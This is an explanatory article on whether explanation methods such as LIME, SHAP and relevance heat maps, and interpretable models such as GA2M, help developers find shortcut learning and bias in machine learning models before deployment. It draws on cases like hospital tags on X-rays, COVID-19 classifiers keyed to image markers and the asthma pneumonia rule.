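# Do Explanation Methods Help Find Errors and Bias in Machine Learning Models Before Deployment?

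## What a faulty model looks like and what an explanation adds

A machine learning model gets its rules from examples. To build software that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, a developer collects X-rays that doctors have labelled, and a training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until the outputs mostly match the labels. No person writes the resulting rule, and in a large neural network it is too complex to simply read. Explanation methods present some of that rule, or its effect on a particular prediction, in a form that people can follow.

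The people who build models are also the main users of these methods. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (Idahl, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2020 study of deployed systems by Bhatt and colleagues, which found that engineers and scientists mostly use explanations for debugging. They hope to learn before release whether a model depends on the wrong part of its input, fails on certain cases or has parts it does not need. Researchers disagree about how often explanations reveal these faults.

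### How a faulty model passes its test

Before release, developers usually set aside a random part of their data, train the model on the rest, and score it on the part it has not seen. This catches a model that has merely memorised its training examples, but not one that depends on an accidental pattern in how the data was collected, because a random split puts the same pattern into both parts.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 X-rays, half of which show disease. One of the hospitals that supplied them puts a small tag in the corner of its images and treats sicker patients, so the tag appears on 450 of the 500 diseased X-rays and 50 of the 500 healthy ones. If the model learns to predict disease from the tag alone, it correctly classifies the 450 diseased X-rays with a tag and the 450 healthy ones without, for an accuracy of 90%. It will score about the same on a test set from the same pool.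 At a hospital that uses no tags, the model classifies every patient as healthy. If half the patients there are ill, its accuracy is 50% and it misses every ill patient.

The tag is a spurious feature, an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. Many researchers call such a feature a shortcut, and *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) treats the two terms as largely synonymous.

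Developers could have found the fault in the original data, but only if they had thought to separate the X-rays by whether they had a tag. A slice is a subset of the data that shares some property, and the model scores zero on the slice of diseased X-rays without a tag. Its worst-group accuracy (its accuracy on the group where it does worst) is therefore also zero, even though its average accuracy is 90%.

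More data of the same kind would not show which rule a model has learned. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules fit the data perfectly: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. The network had learned position, and when the experimenters moved the objects, it did no better than guessing. On test pictures that follow the same pattern as the training pictures, all three rules would score equally well.

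*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a real case like that of the hospital tag. The researchers pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% did. They measured performance as AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random pneumonia case above a random case without pneumonia, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Sorting the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Their neural network reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

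That drop could have other causes, since the Indiana patients differed in other ways and the labels came from a different process. So the team also built artificial training sets that differed only in the gap between the two hospitals' pneumonia rates. When the rates were equal, the network scored 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the other hospital, it scored 0.899 on the training hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. As the hospital became a better predictor of pneumonia, the network's score rose on the training hospitals and fell in Indiana. This pattern is much stronger evidence of a shortcut than the drop alone.

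Finding information about the hospital in a model is weaker evidence of a fault. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, warns that being able to identify the hospital from a model's internal numbers does not show that the model's diagnoses depend on it. In one experiment the review describes, a filter cut the AUC for identifying the hospital from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for the disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. The model apparently did not need most of its information about the hospital to diagnose the disease.

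The problem also occurs outside medicine. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) collects cases including image classifiers that relied on photographers' tags and a sheet-metal quality model that relied on production speed instead of the forces applied to the metal.

### Where faults come from

A spurious feature is only one kind of fault. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) sorts faults by where the defect enters.

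- **Training data.** The inputs or labels are defective. The hospital tag belongs here, and so do X-rays with the wrong diagnosis attached.
- **Model parameters.** A bug in the code might, for example, reset some of a trained network's parameters to random values.
- **Test-time inputs.** The model is sound, but it receives inputs unlike those it trained on, or somebody has prepared them differently.

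The scheme covers only standard supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, and its inventors concede that it may not fit faults with several causes. It is useful because an explanation could plausibly help with one kind of fault and not another, which they went on to test. Idahl and colleagues add that a reset network gives wrong answers, so ordinary accuracy monitoring will expose it. Explanations are most useful when a model gives correct answers for the wrong reasons.

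Unequal treatment of groups can fall under several categories of this scheme, which classifies defects by how they arose rather than by whom they harm. It can harm patients even when a model is never moved to a new hospital. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, studied CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays and their written reports. Its accuracy matched or beat that of radiologists on several conditions. Yet it wrongly labelled women, patients aged 18 to 40 and Black patients as healthy more often than others, and the gaps were wider than the radiologists' own. On a Spanish dataset, the rate of missed findings differed between women and men by more than 5% for 31 of 48 findings.

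General-purpose language models have shown related differences. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 diagnostic cases, each in eight versions that differed in the patient's stated race and sex. The models showed ten significant differences in accuracy with basic prompts and none when prompted to reason step by step.

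Wasted capacity is a milder fault than error, since it only makes a model use more computation than it needs. Moumen, Sun and Woodland (2026), in *Measuring the Redundancy of Decoder Layers in SpeechLLMs*, call a layer redundant if removing it does little damage. They removed 43.8% of the layers in the language component of one speech recogniser. After brief retraining, its error rate on clean speech rose from 2.65% to 3.28%, within the tolerance they had set. Cutting 40% made the same model 35% faster. *Drop-Then-Recovery* (2026) reports that four robot-control models matched or exceeded their original scores without half of their language layers, though partly because the benchmark had become too easy. Moumen and colleagues chose which layers to cut by comparing the network's internal numbers before and after each block, which examines the inside of the model but produces nothing a person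 would read as an explanation.

### Kinds of explanation

Most explanations are post hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them after the model has been trained. The most common form is feature attribution, which scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. For images, developers display these scores as a heat map. For the model that relies on the hospital tag, a good heat map would highlight the corner of the X-ray where the tag appears rather than the lungs.

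A heat map explains a model's output for one image at a time, in terms of pixels. Concept-based explanation measures how much an output depends on a concept that people can name. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes one such method. To test whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" output, a user collects some striped images and some random ones. The method records the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input, and finds the direction that separates the activations for the two sets. The score is the share of zebra images for which a small change to the activations in that direction raises the zebra output. The user has to supply the concept, so the method will not reveal that a model relies on hospital tags unless the user thinks to test for them.

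Training-point influence ranks training examples by their effect on a given prediction. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, define that effect as how much the model's error on that prediction would change if the example had been missing from training. Retraining the model once for every example would take far too long, so they estimate the change from the model's derivatives.

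An interpretable model needs no separate explanation method, because a person can read from its structure how it reaches its outputs. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of a list of three if-then rules that predicts re-arrest from age and the number of past crimes. If such a list contained the hospital tag, the developer would see it. A post hoc explanation, however, can differ from what the model actually computes, and the degree to which the two match is called faithfulness.

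Newer tools for large language models read the models' activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to break activations into a small number of active features that people can try to label. Other tools produce sentences about activations directly. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained language models to answer plain questions about another model's activations. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), one copy of a model turns an activation into text and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The text scores higher when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original. Researchers call tools that read or change a model's internals white-box tools, and tools that use only its inputs and outputs black-box tools.

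### Finding, repairing and saving time

People who say that explanations help with debugging may mean that they help developers find faults, repair faults, or save time. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) formalizes part of this distinction by defining what a decision-maker gains. The gain in debugging is the repaired model's test performance, while in auditing it is the correct identification of bias in the training data, whether or not anyone then removes it. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) uses the stricter measure for agents that learn by trial and error, testing whether a broken agent completes its task after it is repaired with the explanation's help.

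Experimenters usually work with a planted fault, a defect they put into a model so that they know the right answer. Idahl and colleagues found four set-ups in earlier work.

| Set-up | What happens | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and trust | People see a faulty model's predictions, with or without explanations | They name the wrong reason, and judge whether to trust the model |
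| Model comparison | People see explanations for two models with similar scores, one of them faulty | They prefer the sound model |
| Identify and improve | People see explanations for a faulty model and suggest changes | The changed model performs better |
| Data contamination | Researchers corrupt some training examples, for instance by flipping 10% of the labels | The method uncovers the corrupted examples, and correcting them improves the model |

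The same explanation can easily succeed at one of these and fail at another. In a model comparison, a person may prefer the sound model because its heat maps look tidier, without knowing what is wrong with the other. A developer may correctly identify the hospital tag as the fault, erase it from every image and retrain, but fail to repair the model because it now recognises the hospital some other way. This could happen with the X-rays used by Zech and colleagues. A network they trained to identify the hospital had picked up a metal token that technicians place beside the patient, but it did not need the token, because in a sample of X-rays about 36 of 49 image regions on average were each enough to identify the hospital. The choice of test data also matters, since a model that has stopped using the tag may score below 90% on the old data and better everywhere else.

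None of the four set-ups measures time. Idahl and colleagues distinguish an explanation's effectiveness from its efficiency, meaning how fast a user can detect the fault, and they object that experimenters usually show people only examples in which the fault appears. To illustrate the problem, they deleted every negative review containing the word "movie" from a collection of film reviews. A model trained on the remaining reviews treated the word as a sign of a positive review, and its accuracy fell to 47.5%, about chance, on test sentences containing the word. The word occurred in fewer than 3.3% of sentences, so a developer who read explanations for twenty randomly chosen sentences would have at least an even chance of never seeing it.

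### Three views

Kim and colleagues would explain the finished model. They argue that switching to an interpretable model may be burdensome for people who already have one that works well, and that methods that need no retraining serve them better. Rudin would build a model that people can read directly, at least where the stakes are high, because a developer with a black box and an explanation has two models to troubleshoot instead of one. A third approach relies on behavioural tests, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. Geirhos and colleagues want it to become standard practice to test models on data that differ systematically from the training data, as they did when they moved the stars and moons.

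Many developers combine these approaches, but the case for each depends on claims that experiments can test. Rudin's objection is serious if explanations are often wrong about what a model computes, but matters much less if they are nearly always close. Behavioural testing seems weakest at finding faults that nobody has thought of, since the developer in the X-ray example had to think of the tag before testing for it. Explanations have an advantage here only if they reveal the tag to someone who was not already looking for it. Even then, they may not be worth a developer's time if quicker checks find as many faults or if knowing about the tag does not lead to a better model.

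## The case for explaining a finished model

People who favour post hoc explanation point out that models with the same accuracy can follow very different rules. A developer who can see the rule a model follows can reject a bad model before release, without giving up complex models altogether.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, made this argument with a text classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It was right on 94% of posts held back from training. Explanations of single predictions showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The researchers then collected 819 web pages on each subject, and the classifier was right on only 57.3% of them. They also trained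 a second version after removing many of the misleading features by hand. It was less accurate on the newsgroup posts (88.6%) but more accurate on the web pages (69.0%), so a developer who chose by test score would have released the version that did worse on the web pages.

Reading the data is not always enough to catch this. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people looked through many mistakes on the same collection without noticing its serious problems. They add that many researchers had unwittingly published classifiers with the same weakness.

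Much of the later evidence comes from a group in Berlin around Wojciech Samek, Sebastian Lapuschkin and Klaus-Robert Müller. They call a model that is right for the wrong reason a Clever Hans, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) accept that a developer could in theory work out a model's strategy from its outputs alone, but argue that in practice there are far too many ways to vary an input, and test sets are often small and unrepresentative. With an explanation, the developer at least has an idea of what to vary first.

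### How LIME explains one prediction

Ribeiro and colleagues' method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works on any classifier. It relies on the idea that even a very complicated model may behave almost linearly around one input.

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words in a text or patches of similar pixels in an image.
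2. Make many altered copies of the input, each with a random selection of parts deleted or greyed out.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer it is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model to the weighted results, using only a few of the parts. The coefficient of each part is its score.

The best explanation ξ(x) for an input x is the simple model g that minimises a sum of two terms:

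ξ(x) = argmin over g of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ], where L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the model being explained, z is an altered copy, and z′ is a row of ones and zeros recording which parts the copy still contains. The weight πₓ(z) equals exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as D grows. So L is small when g matches f on nearby copies. Ω penalises complexity, and in Ribeiro and colleagues' version it is infinite for any explanation that uses more than K parts, which rules those explanations out.

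Suppose a model's output depends on only two parts of an X-ray, the hospital tag and a lesion (a patch of damaged tissue). The model estimates the probability of disease as 0.9 with the whole image, 0.8 with the tag alone, 0.3 with the lesion alone and 0.1 with neither. If the whole image has weight 1, each image with one part missing has weight ½ and the image with both missing has weight ¼, the best linear fit to these estimates is about 0.14 + 0.63 × tag + 0.13 × lesion. The tag's coefficient is nearly five times the lesion's, and a developer who saw this would know something was wrong.

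Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers simple enough that they knew which words (at most ten) each prediction depended on. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. The researchers also point out two limits. If a model labels photographs "retro" because they are sepia-toned, LIME can't show this by selecting patches of the image. If the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, a linear explanation will fit badly, although the user can measure how badly.

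Each explanation also covers only one prediction, and nobody will read thousands of explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added a procedure that selects a small set of examples whose explanations together cover the most important features with little repetition.

### Dividing the output fairly

LIME's scores depend on the choice of weights. In the X-ray example, the linear fit gives 0.91 for the whole image while the model gives 0.9, so the scores do not quite account for the output they are supposed to explain. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed fixing this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

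A feature's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the output, averaged over every possible order of adding the features. Two features can be added in two orders.

| Order | Tag adds | Lesion adds |
|---|---|---|
| Tag first | 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 |
| Lesion first | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.15 |

The two values sum to 0.8, which is exactly the difference between the output with both features (0.9) and the output with neither (0.1). For any number of features, the formula is

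φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

where M is the number of features and S runs over every set of features that leaves out feature i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S arrive before i.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up one score per feature, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the scores add up to the model's output (local accuracy), an absent feature scores zero (missingness), and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before (consistency). They also showed that LIME can produce Shapley values with a particular set of weights, which force the linear fit to match the model exactly when all features are present and when none are.

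Calculating the values exactly quickly becomes impractical, because 20 features already have more than a million subsets. Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, therefore estimates the values. Most models cannot run on an incomplete input, so SHAP approximates the output without a feature by averaging the model's outputs over values that feature might have had. The proof guarantees that the scores divide the output fairly, but not that a person who reads them will recognise a fault.

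### The husky and the wolf

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a faulty classifier to test whether people would recognise the fault. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

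The participants were 27 graduate students who had all taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. The model was right about eight pictures and wrong about a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they would trust the model in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same ten pictures with LIME's explanations and answered again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

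| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a big change, but there was no control group. Some of the students might have worked out the answer by looking at the pictures again, especially as the model's only two mistakes revealed the rule it was using. Twelve had already thought of snow before seeing any explanation, though all of them had other guesses too. With a real test set, the revealing mistakes might be hidden among hundreds of others or absent, and explanations could then help more than they did here.

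Every student in the study saw a bad model, so the results cannot show whether the same explanations would also lead people to distrust a good one. Ribeiro and colleagues separately tested whether non-experts could repair the newsgroup classifier by removing misleading words.

### Sorting heat maps from a whole dataset

Lapuschkin and colleagues looked for faults that nobody had planted. They examined a neural network and an older type of image model, a Fisher vector classifier. Both were trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used benchmark of 9,963 photographs, and scored very well on categories such as horses, trains and cars.

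The heat maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the model's output and works backwards. It divides each unit's score among the units that feed into it, in proportion to what they contributed, until every pixel has a score. As with Shapley values, the pixel scores add up to the output.

In pictures of horses, the neural network's heat maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older model's highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a tag naming their source. The benchmark had been public for years, but according to the researchers, nobody had noticed this flaw. They then tested whether the tag affected the models' output. Cutting it out of horse pictures greatly weakened the older model's "horse" output but hardly affected the neural network's. Pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older model's answer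 from "car" to "horse".

A person found that fault by looking at individual heat maps, which is slow. The group developed spectral relevance analysis to try to automate part of this work. The software computes a heat map for every picture in a category, shrinks the maps to the same small size and groups similar ones using spectral clustering. This technique represents the similarities between maps as a matrix and uses the matrix's eigenvalues to estimate how many groups there are. A large gap between consecutive eigenvalues suggests that the maps fall into clearly distinct groups, and so that the model recognises the category in more than one way. A person then looks at a few groups instead of thousands of pictures.

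The analysis found four groups of heat maps for the older model's horse pictures. One group centred on a horse and rider, and another on hurdles and other riding scenery. The other two centred on the source tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones.

The more interesting discovery from the analysis was that the neural network, which had looked sound, was using padding at the edges of pictures to recognise aeroplanes. The network needed square input, so the software had padded the pictures, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue like the sky. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had already inspected heat maps for all 20 categories by eye and missed the problem.

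That result supports the method but also counts against the ordinary way of using heat maps. Experts who were looking for faults and had the right explanations still overlooked one. Clustering helps only if a fault affects enough pictures to form its own cluster, and a person still has to decide which clusters are suspicious. The researchers say the method makes large datasets manageable, but they did not measure how much time it saved.

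### COVID-19 models that read the markings

In 2020 many researchers announced neural networks that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, suspected a problem with the data. Positive X-rays were scarce, so developers had taken them from one collection and the negative ones from another, which meant that any difference between the collections would predict the diagnosis perfectly.

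The team rebuilt the models from their published descriptions. They explained in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that researchers usually release instructions rather than the trained models. They trained the rebuilt models on 408 positive X-rays, which a public repository had gathered from scientific publications and websites, and on negative X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health.

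Before applying any explanation method, the team tested the models on external data. The models did very well on new X-rays from the original collections but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The team considered other causes, but simpler models had the same problem, and so did the original ones when the team counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it. Spurious features were therefore the most likely cause, but the team still did not know which ones.

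Heat maps suggested which parts of the X-rays the model might be relying on. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, arrows added to the picture, and the edges of the image. The team also trained a separate network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. It changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but it also frequently added or removed the side markers.

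Finally, the researchers manually swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The model's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Out of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, no more than four had a larger effect on either image. This is much better evidence than the heat maps alone, because it shows that changing the marker changes the output.

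The order of these steps affects what the case can prove, because the external test had already established that the models were faulty when the explanations suggested where the fault lay. The edits then confirmed the location. DeGrave and colleagues nevertheless argue that explanation should be required before clinical use, because an external test can miss some shortcuts. Their models also used the patient's position in the image, and the positions of positive and negative patients differed in the Spanish data too. A model could therefore score well on that data by using position, even if it had learned little about the disease.

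*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) notes that if two models make identical predictions, one from position and one from disease, their test records will be identical too and cannot tell the models apart. An explanation might reveal the difference. But the paper also reports that the heat maps displayed side markers and lungs in the same way, so the user must already know which is legitimate evidence. Behavioural evidence can also come from outside ordinary test records. The team told the two possibilities apart by editing images into ones that no hospital would have produced.

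Looking at more than a few explanations helps. Janizek said in a 2021 news release from the University of Washington's Allen School that "problems only become clear once you look at many images." DeGrave thought clinical use of these models was rare or nonexistent.

### Faults that pass from one model to many

Developers now often build on a model that somebody else trained on a huge collection of images without task labels. The model turns each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists, and developers train small classifiers on these lists. A fault in the shared model can affect every classifier that uses it.

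Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, adapted layer-wise relevance propagation to explain why a model treats two images as similar, by scoring pairs of regions, one from each image. They applied it to PubMedCLIP, a medical version of the image-and-text model CLIP, and found that the model treated two X-rays of patients with COVID-19 as similar largely because both had writing on them. PubMedCLIP inherited this reliance on text from CLIP, according to *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, a statement from the team's research institute, BIFOLD.

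A COVID-19 classifier built on PubMedCLIP had an accuracy of 88.6%, averaged over the positive and negative classes. It made no mistakes on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health, but it wrongly labelled 10 of only 25 COVID-negative images (40%) from the more varied public repository as positive. Anyone who split the results by source would have seen the problem. Kauffmann and colleagues reply that their explanation did not require knowing the source or having a particular diagnostic task in mind.

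They found related faults in general-purpose models. CLIP used a logo in the corner to match pictures of garbage trucks. When the team put the logo on every truck picture, the accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. Two other models, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, mostly responded to the people in pictures of fish. When the test used only pictures that included people, with the classes rebalanced, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for BarlowTwins. A model trained on labelled pictures lost 2 percentage points on the same fish test and less than 1 on the truck test.

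The clearest practical damage was in factory inspection. One simple detector flags a product as defective if its photograph differs too much from photographs of sound products. Explanations showed that it responded mostly to real defects but also to fine-grained noise in the background. When the researchers switched to a better way of shrinking the photographs, which smooths out such noise, the share of defects that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. Few developers would think to test whether such an improvement makes a detector miss more defects.

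The explanations in this study also led to repairs. Removing the parts of CLIP that responded most to text brought accuracy on the trucks with logos back up to 85.0%. The new way of shrinking the photographs had lowered the detector's F1 score, which counts both missed defects and false alarms, from 0.92 to 0.80. Blurring the photographs before inspection raised it to 0.93. Both repairs worked on conditions the team had already identified as a problem, which is an easier test than new conditions.

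### How often, and compared with what

These cases show that people can use explanations to find serious faults in models that score well, and in a public benchmark that other researchers had used for years. Checks on the models' behaviour then confirmed most of these faults, so people were not just misreading heat maps.

It is much harder to say how often this works. Reviews such as *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* list spurious features found in fields from medical imaging to finance, but they cannot include the faults that people missed, and researchers don't usually publish searches that found nothing. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) comes closer to a systematic count because it compared heat maps with the known locations of defects. Every detector it covered relied on the wrong features in at least some cases. But this result measures how common the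 faults are, not how often explanations find them, and it assumes that the heat maps were right.

There are reasons to expect explanations to miss some faults. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) warns that networks can exploit subtle cues in medical images that people cannot see, and a heat map that highlights such a cue may look normal. *Feature salience* (2026) uses controlled tests with watermarked images to argue that explanations follow whatever stands out rather than what is useful for the task. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that an explanation can help people predict a model's outputs without reproducing its reasoning. But it also allows that explanations may not reliably detect spurious features, which is a large concession for a developer who wants to find faults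 before release.

None of these researchers gave one group of developers explanations and another group the same amount of time with ordinary tests, so a comparison with other methods is also missing. Tests that take little effort can detect some of the same faults. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) cites a study by Haynes and colleagues in which covering the lungs on chest X-rays did not affect how well certain models classified COVID-19. This is strong evidence that the models relied on something other than the lungs, and the test requires no heat map. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each check a dataset for one kind of shortcut. Their results showed that sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, a public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, without anyone having to explain a diagnostic model.

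Both of those tests require someone to suspect the lungs or the sharpness first. The best evidence for explanations is therefore the discovery of the source tag on the horse images and the padding around the aeroplane images, because the researchers say nobody had suspected either.

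## The case for models that can be read directly

Rudin's objection to post hoc explanation starts from the fact that an explanation is itself a model. If it matched the original model in every case, the developer could use it in place of the original. An explanation simpler than the original must therefore be wrong about it somewhere. One that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the developer does not know which cases those are.

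An explanation can predict a model's outputs almost perfectly and still misdescribe how the model reaches them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race had an effect in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that this does not follow. The linear model may give race a weight it does not have in COMPAS, because race is correlated with age and criminal history and COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. Heat maps, on the other hand, leave out too much. For one photograph of a dog, the heat map for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the one for "transverse flute".

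The argument is strongest against explanations that try to imitate the whole model. A partial explanation can still be correct, and one that points to a hospital tag is useful even if it omits everything else. Rudin grants that either an interpretable model or an explanation would have exposed the problem in a network that Zech and colleagues studied, which relied on the word "portable" printed on X-rays.

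For high-stakes decisions, though, Rudin wants models that need no separate explanation. The three-rule list for predicting re-arrest was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida, although COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. The algorithm that produced the list, CORELS, searches for the rules that minimise

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point.

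### How an additive model works

Many problems need more than three rules. A generalized additive model (GAM) is more flexible: it gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, used a version called GA2M, which also includes some pairs of features. For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, the formula is

log( p / (1 − p) ) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

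Here p is the predicted probability, and β₀ is a constant that sets the average risk. Each fⱼ is the curve for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for a pair of features, which the developer can view as a coloured grid. The training procedure fits the curves first. It then ranks every possible pair by how much of the remaining error the pair accounts for, and keeps the top few.

To read a curve, a developer finds the patient's value on the horizontal axis and the score on the vertical one. In a model that predicts death from pneumonia, an average risk of 10% corresponds to a score of about −2.2. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. If nothing else changes the score, the total is −0.85, which converts to a probability of 30%. The developer can check every step of this sum, and the curves and surfaces are the entire model.

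These models are also easy to change. The scores in each curve average zero over the training patients, so a developer can delete a curve without making the predictions too high or too low overall. Redrawing one curve doesn't change the others.

### Why asthma seemed to protect people

In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, an older method that gives each feature a single weight.

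The project also tried a program that learned readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, where treatment greatly reduced their risk. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent asthmatics home without that care.

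A test on held-back data could not have exposed this, because the asthmatics in that data had received intensive care too. Unlike a hospital tag, the pattern is valid evidence for a model that predicts deaths under the usual treatment, and it becomes a fault only when the predictions decide who gets treated. In keynote slides, Caruana (2017) imagines a model with an AUC of 0.95, trained on a million patients, and says it is not safe to use until a human expert can understand and edit it.

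The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned the asthma pattern. They knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthmatic patients, but they worried that the networks had learned other patterns nobody had noticed. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, for instance, a network might predict a lower risk for them. The researchers could not check the networks for such patterns, so they chose logistic regression for patients, despite its lower accuracy.

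Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GA2M on one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients. The model had a term for each of the 46 features and for 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, but this time a developer could fix it by setting the asthma term to zero or making it positive. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, which the original project had not noticed.

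The team already knew about the asthma pattern, so finding it again shows only that the fault is visible in the model, not that a newcomer would recognise it. The other two patterns are better evidence that reading a model can reveal something new. But the researchers only suspected that early treatment caused them, and they wanted further investigation before editing the model.

They also compared its accuracy with that of other methods on the pneumonia data and on a newer task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

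| Model | AUC, pneumonia | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Boosted trees (black box) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Random forest (black box) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |

The table does not include a neural network, but the 1990s networks beat logistic regression on this pneumonia data by about 0.02, which would put them roughly level with the GA2M. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for a later talk, also describes the two as equally accurate.

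The readmission model is much harder to read because it has more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues showed only the six largest terms for each of three patients. With a model that large, a developer still has to examine explanations of single predictions, although these explanations are exact.

### Odd curves and how people edit them

Strange shapes in a curve can reveal errors in the data. The pneumonia model's heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120, and Caruana and colleagues found that no patients had a recorded rate in that range. Hospital staff had apparently treated all such rates as normal and entered them as 0, the value recorded for 91% of patients.

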